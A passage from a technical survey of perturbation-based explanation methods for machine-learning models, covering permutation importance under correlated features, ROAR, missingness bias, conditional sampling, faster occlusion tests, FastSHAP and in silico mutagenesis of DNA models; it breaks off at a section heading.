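Fuzzing research has spread beyond image classifiers. Researchers also fuzz the software libraries and compilers that run neural networks, where failures are easier to recognise because the program crashes or two processors return clearly different results for the same calculation. In driving simulators, a fuzzer can vary the traffic and check for collisions. For language models, it can change the wording of a prompt, but someone has to decide which changes in the answer count as failures. Some newer fuzzers also use importance scores to select which part of an input to mutate.

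## From 2018: doubts about unrealistic masked and shuffled inputs

When a grey square lowers the probability of "dog", it may have hidden evidence of a dog. The square itself may also have affected the output, since the network's training photographs contained no grey squares. A perturbation test measures only the combined effect. From 2018, researchers tried to separate the two effects, and in some tests the unfamiliar input accounted for most of the change.

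Shuffled tables raise the same doubt. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a table that records sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column creates records of pregnant men as often as records of pregnant women. The model has no data on pregnant men, so it has to extrapolate, or predict far from its training data.

### Ten features with known effects

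Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, tested shuffling on artificial data so that they could compare the scores with the truth. The outcome follows the formula

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5·x₇ + 0.8·x₈ + 1.2·x₉ + 1.5·x₁₀ + noise

Every feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise is small. The features are independent except for x₁ and x₂, whose correlation the experimenters can set. All the features have the same scale, so a correct ranking orders them by coefficient, with x₁₀ first, x₉ second and x₁ to x₅ tied for third.

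They generated 2,000 rows, trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model, and shuffled each feature in turn. They repeated this 50 times. When the features were independent, the ranking was correct for all three models. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked them above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉, which has a larger effect. The linear model's ranking stayed correct.

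A second experiment varied the number of rows between 100 and 5,000, with coefficients of 0.8 for x₁ and x₂. Larger tables eliminated the overrating when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

The choice of test also changes results on real data. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou trained a forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under Breiman's shuffling test but low when they shuffled its column and trained a new forest. Someone using Breiman's scores to select features might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which could have made later predictions worse.

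### What a forest predicts where it has no data

A smaller example shows where the error comes from. Here y equals x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ does not affect y but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. On a graph of the two features, the 200 training rows lie close to the diagonal. Shuffling x₂ spreads them over the whole square, including the two corners where one feature is high and the other low.

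Each tree divides the square into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in each one. A rectangle that covers an empty corner must extend far enough to include some training rows. Suppose the shuffle moves a row from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). The right prediction is still 0.1. In some trees the rectangle extends down to the rows near (0.1, 0.1), and the prediction is about right. In others it extends across to the rows near (0.9, 0.9), and the tree predicts about 0.9. If a quarter of the trees do this, the forest predicts 0.3, and the useless feature x₂ looks important.

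In the ten-feature data, x₁ and x₂ both matter, and both scores rise. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou suggest that the two features together carry a strong signal along the diagonal, so the trees split on them more often. Neural networks, which don't use rectangles, make erratic predictions away from the data. When Hooker, Mentch and Zhou trained 100 networks on data like those in the smaller example, the networks disagreed more in the empty corners. Such errors also inflate the scores.

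The linear model avoids the problem because it extends the same straight line beyond the data, which in this case is correct. Replacing a value x with a shuffled value x′ changes its prediction by β(x′ − x), where β is the feature's coefficient. For a feature with a variance of 1, this again raises the squared error by twice the variance of the feature's contribution, or 2β², while averaging the feature out raises it by only β². Neither calculation involves the other features, so correlation with them makes no difference.

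Correlated features and a flexible model therefore distort the ranking only when they occur together, as they often do in practice.

### Removing pixels and retraining the network

Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how unrealistic inputs affect image classifiers. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 network trained on intact photographs was 76.68% accurate on intact photographs and 0.5% accurate on the altered ones. New networks trained from scratch on altered photographs were 63.53% accurate. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, so the fall to 0.5% cannot measure how much information the test removed.

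This is a problem for the deletion score, which judges a heatmap by how fast the output falls as pixels disappear. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a benchmark called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) instead:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

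A better heatmap should make accuracy fall further, because a new network cannot make up for losing pixels that matter. Three common gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, did worse than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients of 15 noisy copies of each image, did much better. The benchmark did not include occlusion heatmaps.

ROAR's retraining takes a lot of computation. Sara Hooker and colleagues compared 18 methods on three image collections, which meant training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 networks in all. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) applied the benchmark to eight methods, with five removal levels and three repeats, or 120 training runs. That was still too many for ImageNet, so the paper used a collection of much smaller images.

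ROAR can also favour the wrong heatmaps. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a heatmap marks the exact shape of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognise. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the benchmark is persistently biased towards blurry heatmaps.

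A more basic objection is that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the heatmap. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR therefore indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, and is less informative about a particular model. Sara Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference, and it affects one of their own examples. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. When they removed the other 12 first, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining but did not fall at all with it. They conclude that the test without retraining gave the wrong answer. But all 16 features share a source of noise, and a least-squares model uses the 12 uninformative ones to cancel it, so the original model did rely on them even though a retrained model didn't need them.

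### Blacked-out patches and crossword puzzles

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 16×16-pixel patches and blacked out more and more of the patches to see which wrong answers a network would give. When half the patches were black, ResNet-50 labelled far too many photographs "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". A photograph with black squares scattered over it looks a little like a crossword, so the network was classifying the mask. The researchers call this effect missingness bias.

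Once the mask covered a quarter of the image, most of the network's new answers were largely unrelated to the original ones. The answers changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first. Replacing the patches with the average colour, a random colour or random noise gave similar results. Blurring reduced the bias, but it also removed less information. Very large patches caused less bias than small ones.

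LIME is particularly vulnerable to this problem because it relies on masks that hide many parts of the input at once. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight different replacement colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The explanations agreed little more than random ones would. They then blacked out the top patches and counted how often the network changed its answer. The black squares had such a large effect that the answer changed at about the same rate whether they covered LIME's patches for that network, its patches for two other networks or randomly chosen patches.

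Vision transformers were much less affected. These networks turn each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position, and their later layers accept any number of tokens. The tester can therefore delete a patch's token instead of painting over the patch. A transformer tested in this way usually kept its answer or changed to a related one, and LIME's patches for it changed the answer faster than random patches did. (Its explanations also agreed perfectly across colours, but only because the method uses no colour.)

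A photograph with missing tokens is still unlike the training data. However, a transformer trained with half its patches missing behaved much like the ordinary one, which supports deleting tokens. Blacking out patches also affected the transformer less than it did ResNet-50, so part of the improvement comes from the type of network.

### Different fillings, different heatmaps

A generative model can fill a masked region with something more natural than a flat colour. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) compared six fillings using the same classifier and search method. Their method, FIDO, learns a probability of keeping each pixel and looks for the smallest region that maintains the classifier's score when the filling covers the rest.

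They judged the heatmaps on 50,000 ImageNet photographs using two measures, and lower is better on both. The localisation error is the share of photographs in which a box around the highlighted region fails to match a human-drawn box. For the saliency metric, they cropped each photograph to the highlighted region, enlarged the crop and ran the classifier on it. This metric is lower when the region is small and the classifier still recognises it.

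| Filling | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the training images | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder (a generative model) | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Generative adversarial network (a stronger generative model) | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The strongest generative model had the best saliency metric and the worst localisation error. Chang and colleagues did not expect its heatmaps to match the human-drawn boxes, because they mark small regions and sometimes the surroundings, such as the net around a fish. This explanation is reasonable, but the table also shows that two people testing the same model on the same photographs can reach different conclusions if they fill the masked regions differently.

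The quality of a generated filling depends on the generative model. As with prediction difference analysis, if the filling restores a dog's head, it hides the classifier's reliance on the head. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) criticises existing generators for imposing too much regularity on their fillings. It proposes knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations but carry no extra information about the outcome.

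### Models that hide their bias

A dishonest developer can exploit altered inputs that are easy to recognise. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that check whether an input looks like real data or like one generated by an explanation method. The classifiers make discriminatory decisions on real data but switch to a harmless rule when they detect an altered input. LIME and SHAP (the software for estimating Shapley values) base their explanations mostly on altered inputs, so they describe the harmless rule.

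Slack and colleagues tried this on criminal records, crime statistics for US communities and German credit applications. The underlying classifiers used only race or, for the credit data, only gender. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. For the criminal records and the community data, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first in every test case. SHAP still ranked the sensitive feature first in some cases. One reason is that Shapley values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread importance over several features.

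The classifiers disguised to deceive SHAP made the same decisions as the originals for only 75% to 91% of real cases, because they sometimes misclassified real data as altered. An auditor could have exposed these particular classifiers without a perturbation test, by comparing their decisions for real people of different races. A model that discriminates through several correlated features would be harder to catch that way. The experiments show that an explanation based on unrealistic inputs is weak evidence of fairness when the developer has a reason to cheat.

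### Remedies and their price

All the remedies need either another model or more training. Conditional sampling replaces a feature's value with one that is plausible given the rest of the row, as Strobl and colleagues did for forests in 2008 by shuffling within groups of similar rows. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, describe a version for any model:

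1. Train a random forest to predict feature j from the other features.
2. Subtract each prediction from the actual value to get a residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals between rows and add them to the predictions.
4. Run the original model on the new rows and measure the rise in error.

Suppose the forest predicts a weight of 85 kg for a tall patient who weighs 90 kg, and 60 kg for a short patient. If the short patient receives the tall patient's residual of +5 kg, the short patient's new weight is 65 kg, whereas an ordinary shuffle could make it 90 kg.

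Refitting means training a new model without the feature and comparing its error with the original model's. Neither model has to extrapolate, but every feature requires another training run.

These methods also change what the score means. In a linear model, for example, two features might each have a coefficient of 1 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. Once the second feature is known, only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of the first feature's variance remains. Conditional sampling of the first feature therefore raises the squared error by 2 × 0.19 = 0.38, compared with 2 for an ordinary shuffle. An independent feature with a variance of 1 and a coefficient of 0.5 would score 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 and rank higher.

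Refitting without one of the two correlated features raises the error by 0.19, because the other feature supplies most of the missing information. Refitting without both raises it by 3.8, which is the variance of their sum. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou therefore recommend removing pairs of features as well as single ones. The same kind of redundancy gives both inputs of an OR function a leave-one-out score of zero.

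According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), these low scores seriously underestimate the importance of correlated features, and shuffling within groups of similar rows can still cause extrapolation. When there are many other features, few rows are alike in all of them, so the groups have to be wide. A score of 0.38 is reasonable for deciding whether a measurement is worth taking in addition to the others, but too low for judging how much the outcome depends on that measurement.

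Even with retraining, a shuffling test can call an input important when it adds no information. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou added noise features to their ten-feature formula, each with a correlation of 0.7 to one of the original features. The noise features added no information about the outcome beyond what the original features provided, so a test with a 5% error rate should have called them important about 5% of the time. When the test shuffled the noise features and trained a new model, it called them important far more often in many settings. With conditional samples or knockoffs in place of the shuffled values, the rate stayed near 5%. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou regard conditional sampling followed by retraining as essentially the gold standard. It also takes the most computation, because it requires both kinds of extra model.

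| Remedy | What the tester needs | Example of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional sampling | A model that predicts each feature from the others | 20 small extra models for a table with 20 columns |
| Generated fillings | A generative model for the inputs | About one minute per image on a graphics card for Chang and colleagues, or 35 days for 50,000 images |
| Training with masks | One new training run | About 20 hours on four graphics cards for Jain and colleagues' ResNet-50 |
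| Refitting without the feature | One new training run per feature | 20 training runs for a table with 20 columns |

Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with half the image patches blacked out at random. Blacking out the patches LIME picked then changed the network's answers faster than blacking out random ones. A company can train its next classifier this way at little extra cost. If it retrains a classifier already in use, the results describe the retrained network and may not hold for the original.

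### Auditing one model or studying the data

The criticism of shuffling is strongest when the tester uses a model to learn about the world. An auditor may instead want to know how one model behaves, including on unusual inputs. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou make this distinction and limit their criticism to cases where the goal is to learn about the underlying relationship.

Unusual inputs do occur. A clerk can tick the wrong box and record a man as pregnant, a sensor can fail, and dirt can cover part of a camera lens. If a classifier labels any picture covered in black spots as a crossword puzzle, its users need to know. In the example where y depends only on x₁, the forest does split on x₂, and its predictions will be wrong if x₂ ever stops following x₁. A high shuffling score is a useful warning of that, but it does not mean that the forest's accuracy on ordinary data depends on x₂ to the same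 degree.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give separate measures for one model and for a whole class of good models. For a single model they use a ratio:

model reliance = (expected error with the feature shuffled) / (expected error with the feature intact)

A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error. They then consider every model in a chosen class, such as all linear models, whose error is at most a small amount ε above that of a reference model. These models make up the Rashomon set, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the set.

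Suppose two columns are identical copies of a feature with variance 1, and the outcome equals that feature plus independent noise with variance 1. A model that gives weight a to the first copy and 1 − a to the second makes the same predictions for any a. Shuffling the first copy raises the expected squared error from 1 to 1 + 2a². For a between 0 and 1, model reliance on the first copy therefore runs from 1 to 3. Testing one model gives a single value in this range. The lower end, 1, means that a good model could ignore the first copy entirely.

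Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary model that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. They could not examine the model, but they had its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. They looked at a broad class of models that predicted these scores well and calculated how much such models could rely on race, sex and possible stand-ins for them. They concluded that these were probably not the dominant factors in the score. To reach this conclusion, they assumed that at least one good model in their class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which they could not check directly. Even if they are right, COMPAS could still rely on race to some extent, which could be unacceptable.

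Finding the range requires searching over all the good models in the class. Fisher and colleagues showed how to do this for linear models and a family of more flexible ones, but left neural networks as an open problem. Their ratio also uses ordinary shuffling, so the model may have to extrapolate. They also offer a conditional version, which Hooker, Mentch and Zhou prefer.

### Statistical results from 2023 to 2026

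More test data do not fix the problem with correlated features. Chamma and colleagues proved this for linear models. Suppose the outcome equals x₁ plus noise, x₂ is useless but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, and both have a variance of 1. A slightly wrong model might predict 0.9·x₁ + 0.1·x₂. Apart from the noise, its squared error is 0.002 on the intact data, because the two small mistakes nearly cancel out. Shuffling x₂ stops them from cancelling and raises the error to 0.02. The importance score is the increase, 0.018, which stays the same however many test rows there are, so with enough rows x₂ will pass a significance test. If the two features were independent, the error would be 0.02 both before and after the shuffle, and the score would be zero.

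Chamma and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the conditional score of a useless feature approaches zero as the training and test data grow. They compared both tests on simulated tables with 300 rows and 100 features, using a neural network as the model. As the correlation between features rose, ordinary shuffling had a false alarm rate above the intended 5%, while the conditional test stayed at 5%. The two tests were almost equally good at ranking the features. Conditional sampling may therefore be much more useful to a tester who needs p-values than to one who only wants to know which features matter most.

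Those p-values are disputed. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) reports that the conditional test can identify useless features if either the model or the conditional sampler is good. But it cites a 2025 proof that standard t-tests are not valid for these scores, because the variance of a useless feature's score also shrinks towards zero. It proposes a different test with guarantees that hold for limited amounts of data.

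*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) sets out four rules for reliable explanations and proves that permutation importance breaks one of them when features are correlated or redundant. A feature's score need not shrink even when the feature becomes almost an exact copy of another. The 2β² result for linear models shows the same property, and there the score correctly describes a fixed model. The property is a fault only if a redundant feature ought to score near zero.

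Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, leave permutation importance out of their main list of sound measures because, as the data grow, it does not approach a meaningful property of the population. Refitting and conditional sampling do. Both estimate the total Sobol index, which measures how much predictive accuracy depends on information that only this feature provides. (For independent features, Ramosaj and Pauly had proved in 2019 that permutation importance also approaches a sensible value.)

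According to Paillard and colleagues, the main source of error in these estimates is usually the model's own inaccuracy. Many researchers train several models and average their importance scores, which makes the result more stable but leaves each model's mistakes in place. Paillard and colleagues recommend averaging the models' predictions instead and measuring importance once on the combined model. Measured by squared error, the combined model is always at least as accurate as its members are on average. This approach needs no more training than averaging the scores, and it gave more accurate scores in their benchmarks, particularly with flexible models.

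Other researchers have tried to keep the shuffle while limiting the problems it causes. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) argues that even knockoffs and conditional reliance force some extrapolation, and proposes three ways to keep the new values closer to the data. One of them converts each feature to a bell curve, replaces its values with knockoffs and converts the results back. In the paper's experiments, the restricted versions were much better at identifying the features that had generated the outcome. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) provides a test that detects when extrapolation has made permutation scores unreliable. A tester can use it to decide whether the ordinary shuffle is good enough before running one of the alternatives.

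## From 2019: making the tests affordable on large datasets

Conditional samples, generated fillings and retraining all add computation to tests that were already slow. Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations*, cite a case in which explaining one image took 500,000 runs and an hour on a graphics card. Researchers have since reduced the arithmetic in each run, the number of runs, and the work repeated from one input to the next.

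### Recomputing only what the patch can change

A 16-pixel square covers about 0.5% of a 224×224 image. An ordinary occlusion test still recomputes the whole network every time the square moves, although nearly all the pixels are the same as before. Nakandala and colleagues' tool, Krypton, avoids much of this work:

1. Run the network on the intact image and store the output of every layer.
2. Place the square and calculate which part of the first layer's output it can affect.
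3. Recompute only that part, using the stored values for everything around it.
4. Treat the recomputed part as the changed patch for the next layer, and continue to the last convolutional or pooling layer.
5. Run any remaining layers in full.

The changed region grows on the way. If a layer has filters K positions wide and moves them S positions at a time, then

new width = (old width + K − 1) / S, rounded up

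and the new width can't exceed that of the layer. VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers with 3×3 filters, arranged in five blocks, and pooling halves the width of the grid after each block. For a 16-pixel square in the middle of the image, the formula gives these widths:

| Block of VGG16 | Width of the grid | Width recomputed in the block's last convolution | Share of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 20 | 0.8% |
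| 2 | 112 | 15 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 56 | 14 | 6% |
| 4 | 28 | 14 | 25% |
| 5 | 14 | 14 | 100% |

By the last block, nothing is left to reuse. Recomputation across all 13 layers takes about 15% of the multiplications in a full pass, so the speed-up can't exceed about seven times.

Nakandala and colleagues measured the actual speed-ups with a 16-pixel square moved in 4-pixel steps. The exact mode produces the same heatmap as an ordinary occlusion test. The approximate mode loses some accuracy, and the figures for it come from retinal scans.

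| Network | Exact, processor | Exact, graphics card | Approximate, processor | Approximate, graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 5.4 times | 3.9 times | 34.5 times | 16 times |
| ResNet18 | 2.1 times | 1.6 times | 14.8 times | 6.2 times |
| Inception3 | 1.5 times | 0.7 times | 8.0 times | 4.5 times |

On a graphics card, exact reuse made Inception3 slower because its layers split into many branches, and cutting out and pasting back small regions makes the card wait for memory. An early version of Krypton copied the regions one after another and was slower than rerunning the whole network, so Nakandala and colleagues wrote code to copy them in parallel. Like gradient methods, Krypton needs access to the network's internals.

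The approximate mode stops the changed region from growing beyond a set share of each layer. This loses little accuracy because the outer edge of the region depends on the patch through only a few connections, while the centre depends on it through many. Krypton picks the share by comparing approximate and exact heatmaps for about 30 sample images, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. With a target of 0.9, about 80% of the heatmaps scored above the target and all scored above 0.8. A heatmap with high overall similarity could still be missing one small spot that a radiologist would want to see.

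### Why attention layers prevent exact reuse

Krypton works because a convolution's output at each position depends only on nearby inputs. In an attention layer, the main component of a transformer, the output at each position depends on the whole input. For each position, the layer computes a set of weights that add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average over all positions. Changing one position alters both the values being averaged and the weights, so it changes the output everywhere.

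A vision transformer that cuts a 224×224 image into 16-pixel patches has 196 tokens. Covering one patch changes one token at the input and all 196 after the first attention layer. In a network with twelve such layers, the tester could reuse part of the first and nothing exactly after that. (Language models that read only from left to right can still reuse their work on the text before a change.)

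With transformers, the tester can instead save computation by deleting tokens rather than painting over patches. Deleting half the tokens halves the total computation done on individual tokens and cuts the number of comparisons between pairs of tokens to a quarter. This helps with LIME's masks but hardly at all with a small sliding square, which covers few tokens.

### Searching coarsely, then finely

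A lesion usually takes up a small part of a retinal scan, so most positions of a sliding square reveal nothing. In its approximate mode, Krypton first moves the square in large steps of S₁ pixels. It then returns to the fraction r of the image where the probability fell most and repeats the test there in small steps of S₂ pixels. The number of passes falls by a factor of

S₁² / (S₂² + r × S₁²)

With steps of 16 and 4 pixels and r = 1/4, the factor is 256 / (16 + 64) = 3.2. Larger first steps can't raise it above 1/r, which is 4 here.

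The user has to guess r. Nakandala and colleagues chose 0.1 for retinal scans and 0.4 for chest X-rays, where signs of pneumonia can cover a large area. This is one reason the highest speed-up on the X-rays was 13.8 times instead of 34.5. The coarse search can miss a region much smaller than the square, and it leaves gaps if its step is wider than the square. Like any leave-one-out test, it also misses regions that can substitute for each other, because it covers only one at a time.

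### Testing features in groups

Grouping columns can also reduce the number of passes needed for tables. Suppose ten of a table's 1,000 columns matter. A tester can shuffle 50 blocks of 20 columns, then test single columns only in the blocks that raised the error. This takes at most 50 + 10 × 20 = 250 shuffles instead of 1,000. The block test also detects reliance on redundant columns if they are in the same block.

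However, a low score for a block doesn't always mean that its columns are useless. In *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025) study models that add up a separate function of each feature, sometimes with extra terms for pairs. They define a group's importance as the average size of its members' summed contributions. The model has already computed these contributions, so scoring a new group requires no retraining and almost no extra computation.

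In one experiment, x and z are nearly equal, and the label is 1 whenever x is larger than z. The model learns a large positive contribution from x and a large negative one from z. These nearly cancel in most rows, so the pair scores lower than either feature alone, even though the two together determine the label. A tester who dropped every low-scoring block would lose both features. Measuring the model's error after shuffling x and z together would prevent this mistake, because the model would then do no better than guessing.

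The saving is larger when the tester wants to know which pairs of features interact, because 50 features form 1,225 pairs. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) first measures how much each feature's effect depends on all the others combined, then tests pairs only among the 12 features with the highest values. With 50 features, this took 4 seconds per prediction instead of 41 and found as many of the interacting pairs as testing all 1,225. The artificial data suited the method because exactly ten features interacted, so a cutoff of 12 could include them all. With real data, the tester does not know in advance how many features to keep.

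### How many samples are enough

A tester who replaces a feature with values from other rows has to decide how many rows to sample. Oh measured how much the results vary by repeating such tests 30 times for each of several predictions, across six datasets and six kinds of model. The spread of a feature's importance score was 0.27 of the score with 10 sampled rows, 0.08 with 100 and 0.03 with 500. For the part of the feature's effect that depends on other features, the spread was almost the same, at 0.25, 0.08 and 0.03 of the importance score.

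As with sampled Shapley values, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Oh's method takes 3np + n passes to explain one prediction with p features and n sampled rows. For 20 features, that is 6,100 passes with 100 rows and 30,500 with 500. A spread of 0.08 is small enough to tell two features apart when one scores twice as high as the other, but two features whose scores differ by 5% could easily swap ranks.

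For a global question, the tester can also use fewer rows. Suppose shuffling a column makes 5% of the predictions newly wrong and 1% newly right, so that accuracy falls by 4 percentage points. The typical error of this estimate is about 0.8 points with 1,000 rows, 0.24 with 10,000 and 0.024 with a million, so for most decisions 10,000 rows are as useful as a million.

When the number of passes is fixed, testing new rows is better than reshuffling the same ones. Reshuffling reduces the random error from which value lands in which row, but not the error from which rows the tester chose. New rows reduce both. Reshuffling is still useful when the dataset is small and the tester has already used every row.

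### Training a network to predict the scores

Sampling doesn't help when every input needs an explanation, as when a hospital shows a heatmap with each scan. Ordinary methods compute each explanation from scratch, even after explaining a thousand similar scans. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, instead train a second network, the explainer, to estimate the Shapley values of all of an input's features in one pass.

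Computing exact Shapley values for a training set would be far too expensive, so the explainer learns from single masks:

1. Pick a training input and a random mask, using the same mask probabilities as KernelSHAP.
2. Run the model on the masked input and on a fully hidden one, and take the difference between the outputs.
3. Add up the explainer's scores for the features that the mask keeps.
4. Adjust the explainer to reduce the squared gap between the two numbers.

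If the model's output is 0.6 with the mask and 0.1 with everything hidden, the scores of the kept features should add up to 0.5. If the explainer's scores for them add up to 0.3, the gap is 0.2. The Shapley values can't be worked out from a single mask, but Jethani and colleagues proved that a flexible enough explainer with enough data would produce them exactly, provided its scores add up to the model's full output. By default they also train a substitute for the original model that can handle missing features. This reduces the problem of unrealistic inputs, but the scores then describe the substitute.

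They compared the running times on two image collections, dividing each image into 196 patches.

| Minutes needed | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP, training | 694 | 146 |
| FastSHAP, explaining 1,000 images | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP, explaining 1,000 images | 454 | 1,090 |
| Grad-CAM, explaining 1,000 images | 0.38 | 0.30 |

At these speeds, the time saved over KernelSHAP exceeds the time spent training the explainer after about 1,500 images from CIFAR-10 or 135 from Imagenette. For a million CIFAR-10 images, FastSHAP would take about 12 hours including training, and KernelSHAP would take more than ten months.

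Jethani and colleagues could check FastSHAP's accuracy only on tabular data, where they ran KernelSHAP until its scores settled and treated those scores as correct. On three datasets with 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per input to match FastSHAP's accuracy, and the most efficient sampling method needed 200 to 500. FastSHAP is therefore about as accurate as a moderately long sampling run, but a tester who wants more precise scores for one important input can't get them by running FastSHAP again.

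The image tests used versions of the deletion and insertion scores. FastSHAP had the best deletion score, but its lead over Grad-CAM on Imagenette was small (0.51 against 0.52, where lower is better). Grad-CAM also needs no training. A slow version of KernelSHAP had the best insertion score on both image collections.

An explainer is also least reliable on unusual inputs, which may be the ones an auditor most needs to check. It learns from ordinary inputs, so its scores for an unusual one are guesses based on different cases, whereas an occlusion test runs the model on the unusual input itself. The company must also retrain the explainer if it updates the model.

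### Trying every mutation in a genome

Biologists run some of the largest perturbation tests. Their models read a stretch of DNA and predict a property such as how active a nearby gene will be. To find which bases affect the prediction, a biologist replaces each base in turn with each of the three alternatives. This is called in silico saturation mutagenesis. A sequence of L bases takes 3L passes through the model, plus one for the original. *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* describes a screen of 80 positions, which required 240 altered copies of every sequence.

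Testing with DNA avoids one difficulty of testing with images, because replacing a base produces an ordinary mutation and the altered sequence still looks like DNA. Redundancy is still a problem, for instance when a protein can bind at either of two sites.

DeepSEA, published in 2015, was an early model that researchers used in this way. It scores a mutation by the logarithm of the ratio between the predictions with and without the mutation (*Deep learning approaches for non-coding genetic variant effect prediction*). A later version, Beluga, takes 2,000 bases as input and predicts 2,002 properties of the DNA. One screen takes 6,000 passes, each returning all 2,002 predictions, so it produces about 12 million scores.

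Nair, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020), in *fastISM*, applied Krypton's idea to DNA. A mutation at position 500 of a 1,000-base sequence affects only a narrow band in the early layers, so their software recomputes that band and reuses the rest. This made screens more than ten times as fast for commonly used convolutional networks. Schreiber, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating in silico saturation mutagenesis using compressed sensing*, point out that fastISM still needs as many passes and is faster only when it processes many sequences at once. They used compressed sensing, a technique that recovers a signal that is mostly zeros from a few mixed measurements. It suits this problem because each mutation leaves most of a convolutional layer unchanged.

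Gradients can approximate a full screen with less computation. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* describes a method that averages the gradient along a path from the real sequence towards one made entirely of a single base, such as G. Its developers tuned the length of the path on 412 RNA sequences by comparing the results with those of full screens. They found that the quality of the approximation depends on the model's complexity, so a biologist with a new model would still need to run some full screens.

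Full screens are still common. *Decoding exon inclusion in the human brain reveals more divergent splicing mechanisms* reports one that covered 9,929 exons (the segments of a gene that cells keep when they edit its RNA) and averaged the predictions over five runs. A screen of that size takes about 149 million passes for every 1,000 bases of input per exon.

Current models read much longer sequences. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model that takes in a million bases and makes thousands of predictions, some for individual bases. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis* explains that AlphaGenome contains a transformer that works on blocks of 128 bases. A single mutation can therefore affect the calculation for all of the roughly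 8,000 blocks, so earlier calculations can be reused exactly only in the convolutional layers before the transformer.

According to arxiviq's summary of *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, scoring one mutation takes less than a second on an H100 graphics card. At one second each, testing all three possible substitutions at every base would take ten minutes for a 200-base stretch and about 35 days for the full million bases.

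In September 2026, Google DeepMind released *AlphaGenome Atlas*, which contains predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the human genome, three for each of about 3 billion positions. Previously, researchers had to run such a model on one variant at a time or test variants in the laboratory (Fortune, 2026). At one second per change, the computation would take 285 years on one card, or about three and a half months on a thousand. The dataset is one petabyte (Avsec, *AlphaGenome Atlas*), or about 110 kilobytes per change.

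Like FastSHAP, the Atlas replaces repeated work with one large computation, but it stores the model's own predictions rather than a second network's estimates. Its main limit is that it covers only one change at a time, because the roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs are far too many to precompute. If two sites can compensate for each other, changing either one alone may therefore look harmless. A biologist who suspects this has to run the model on the double mutation.

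### Removing objects from a whole image collection

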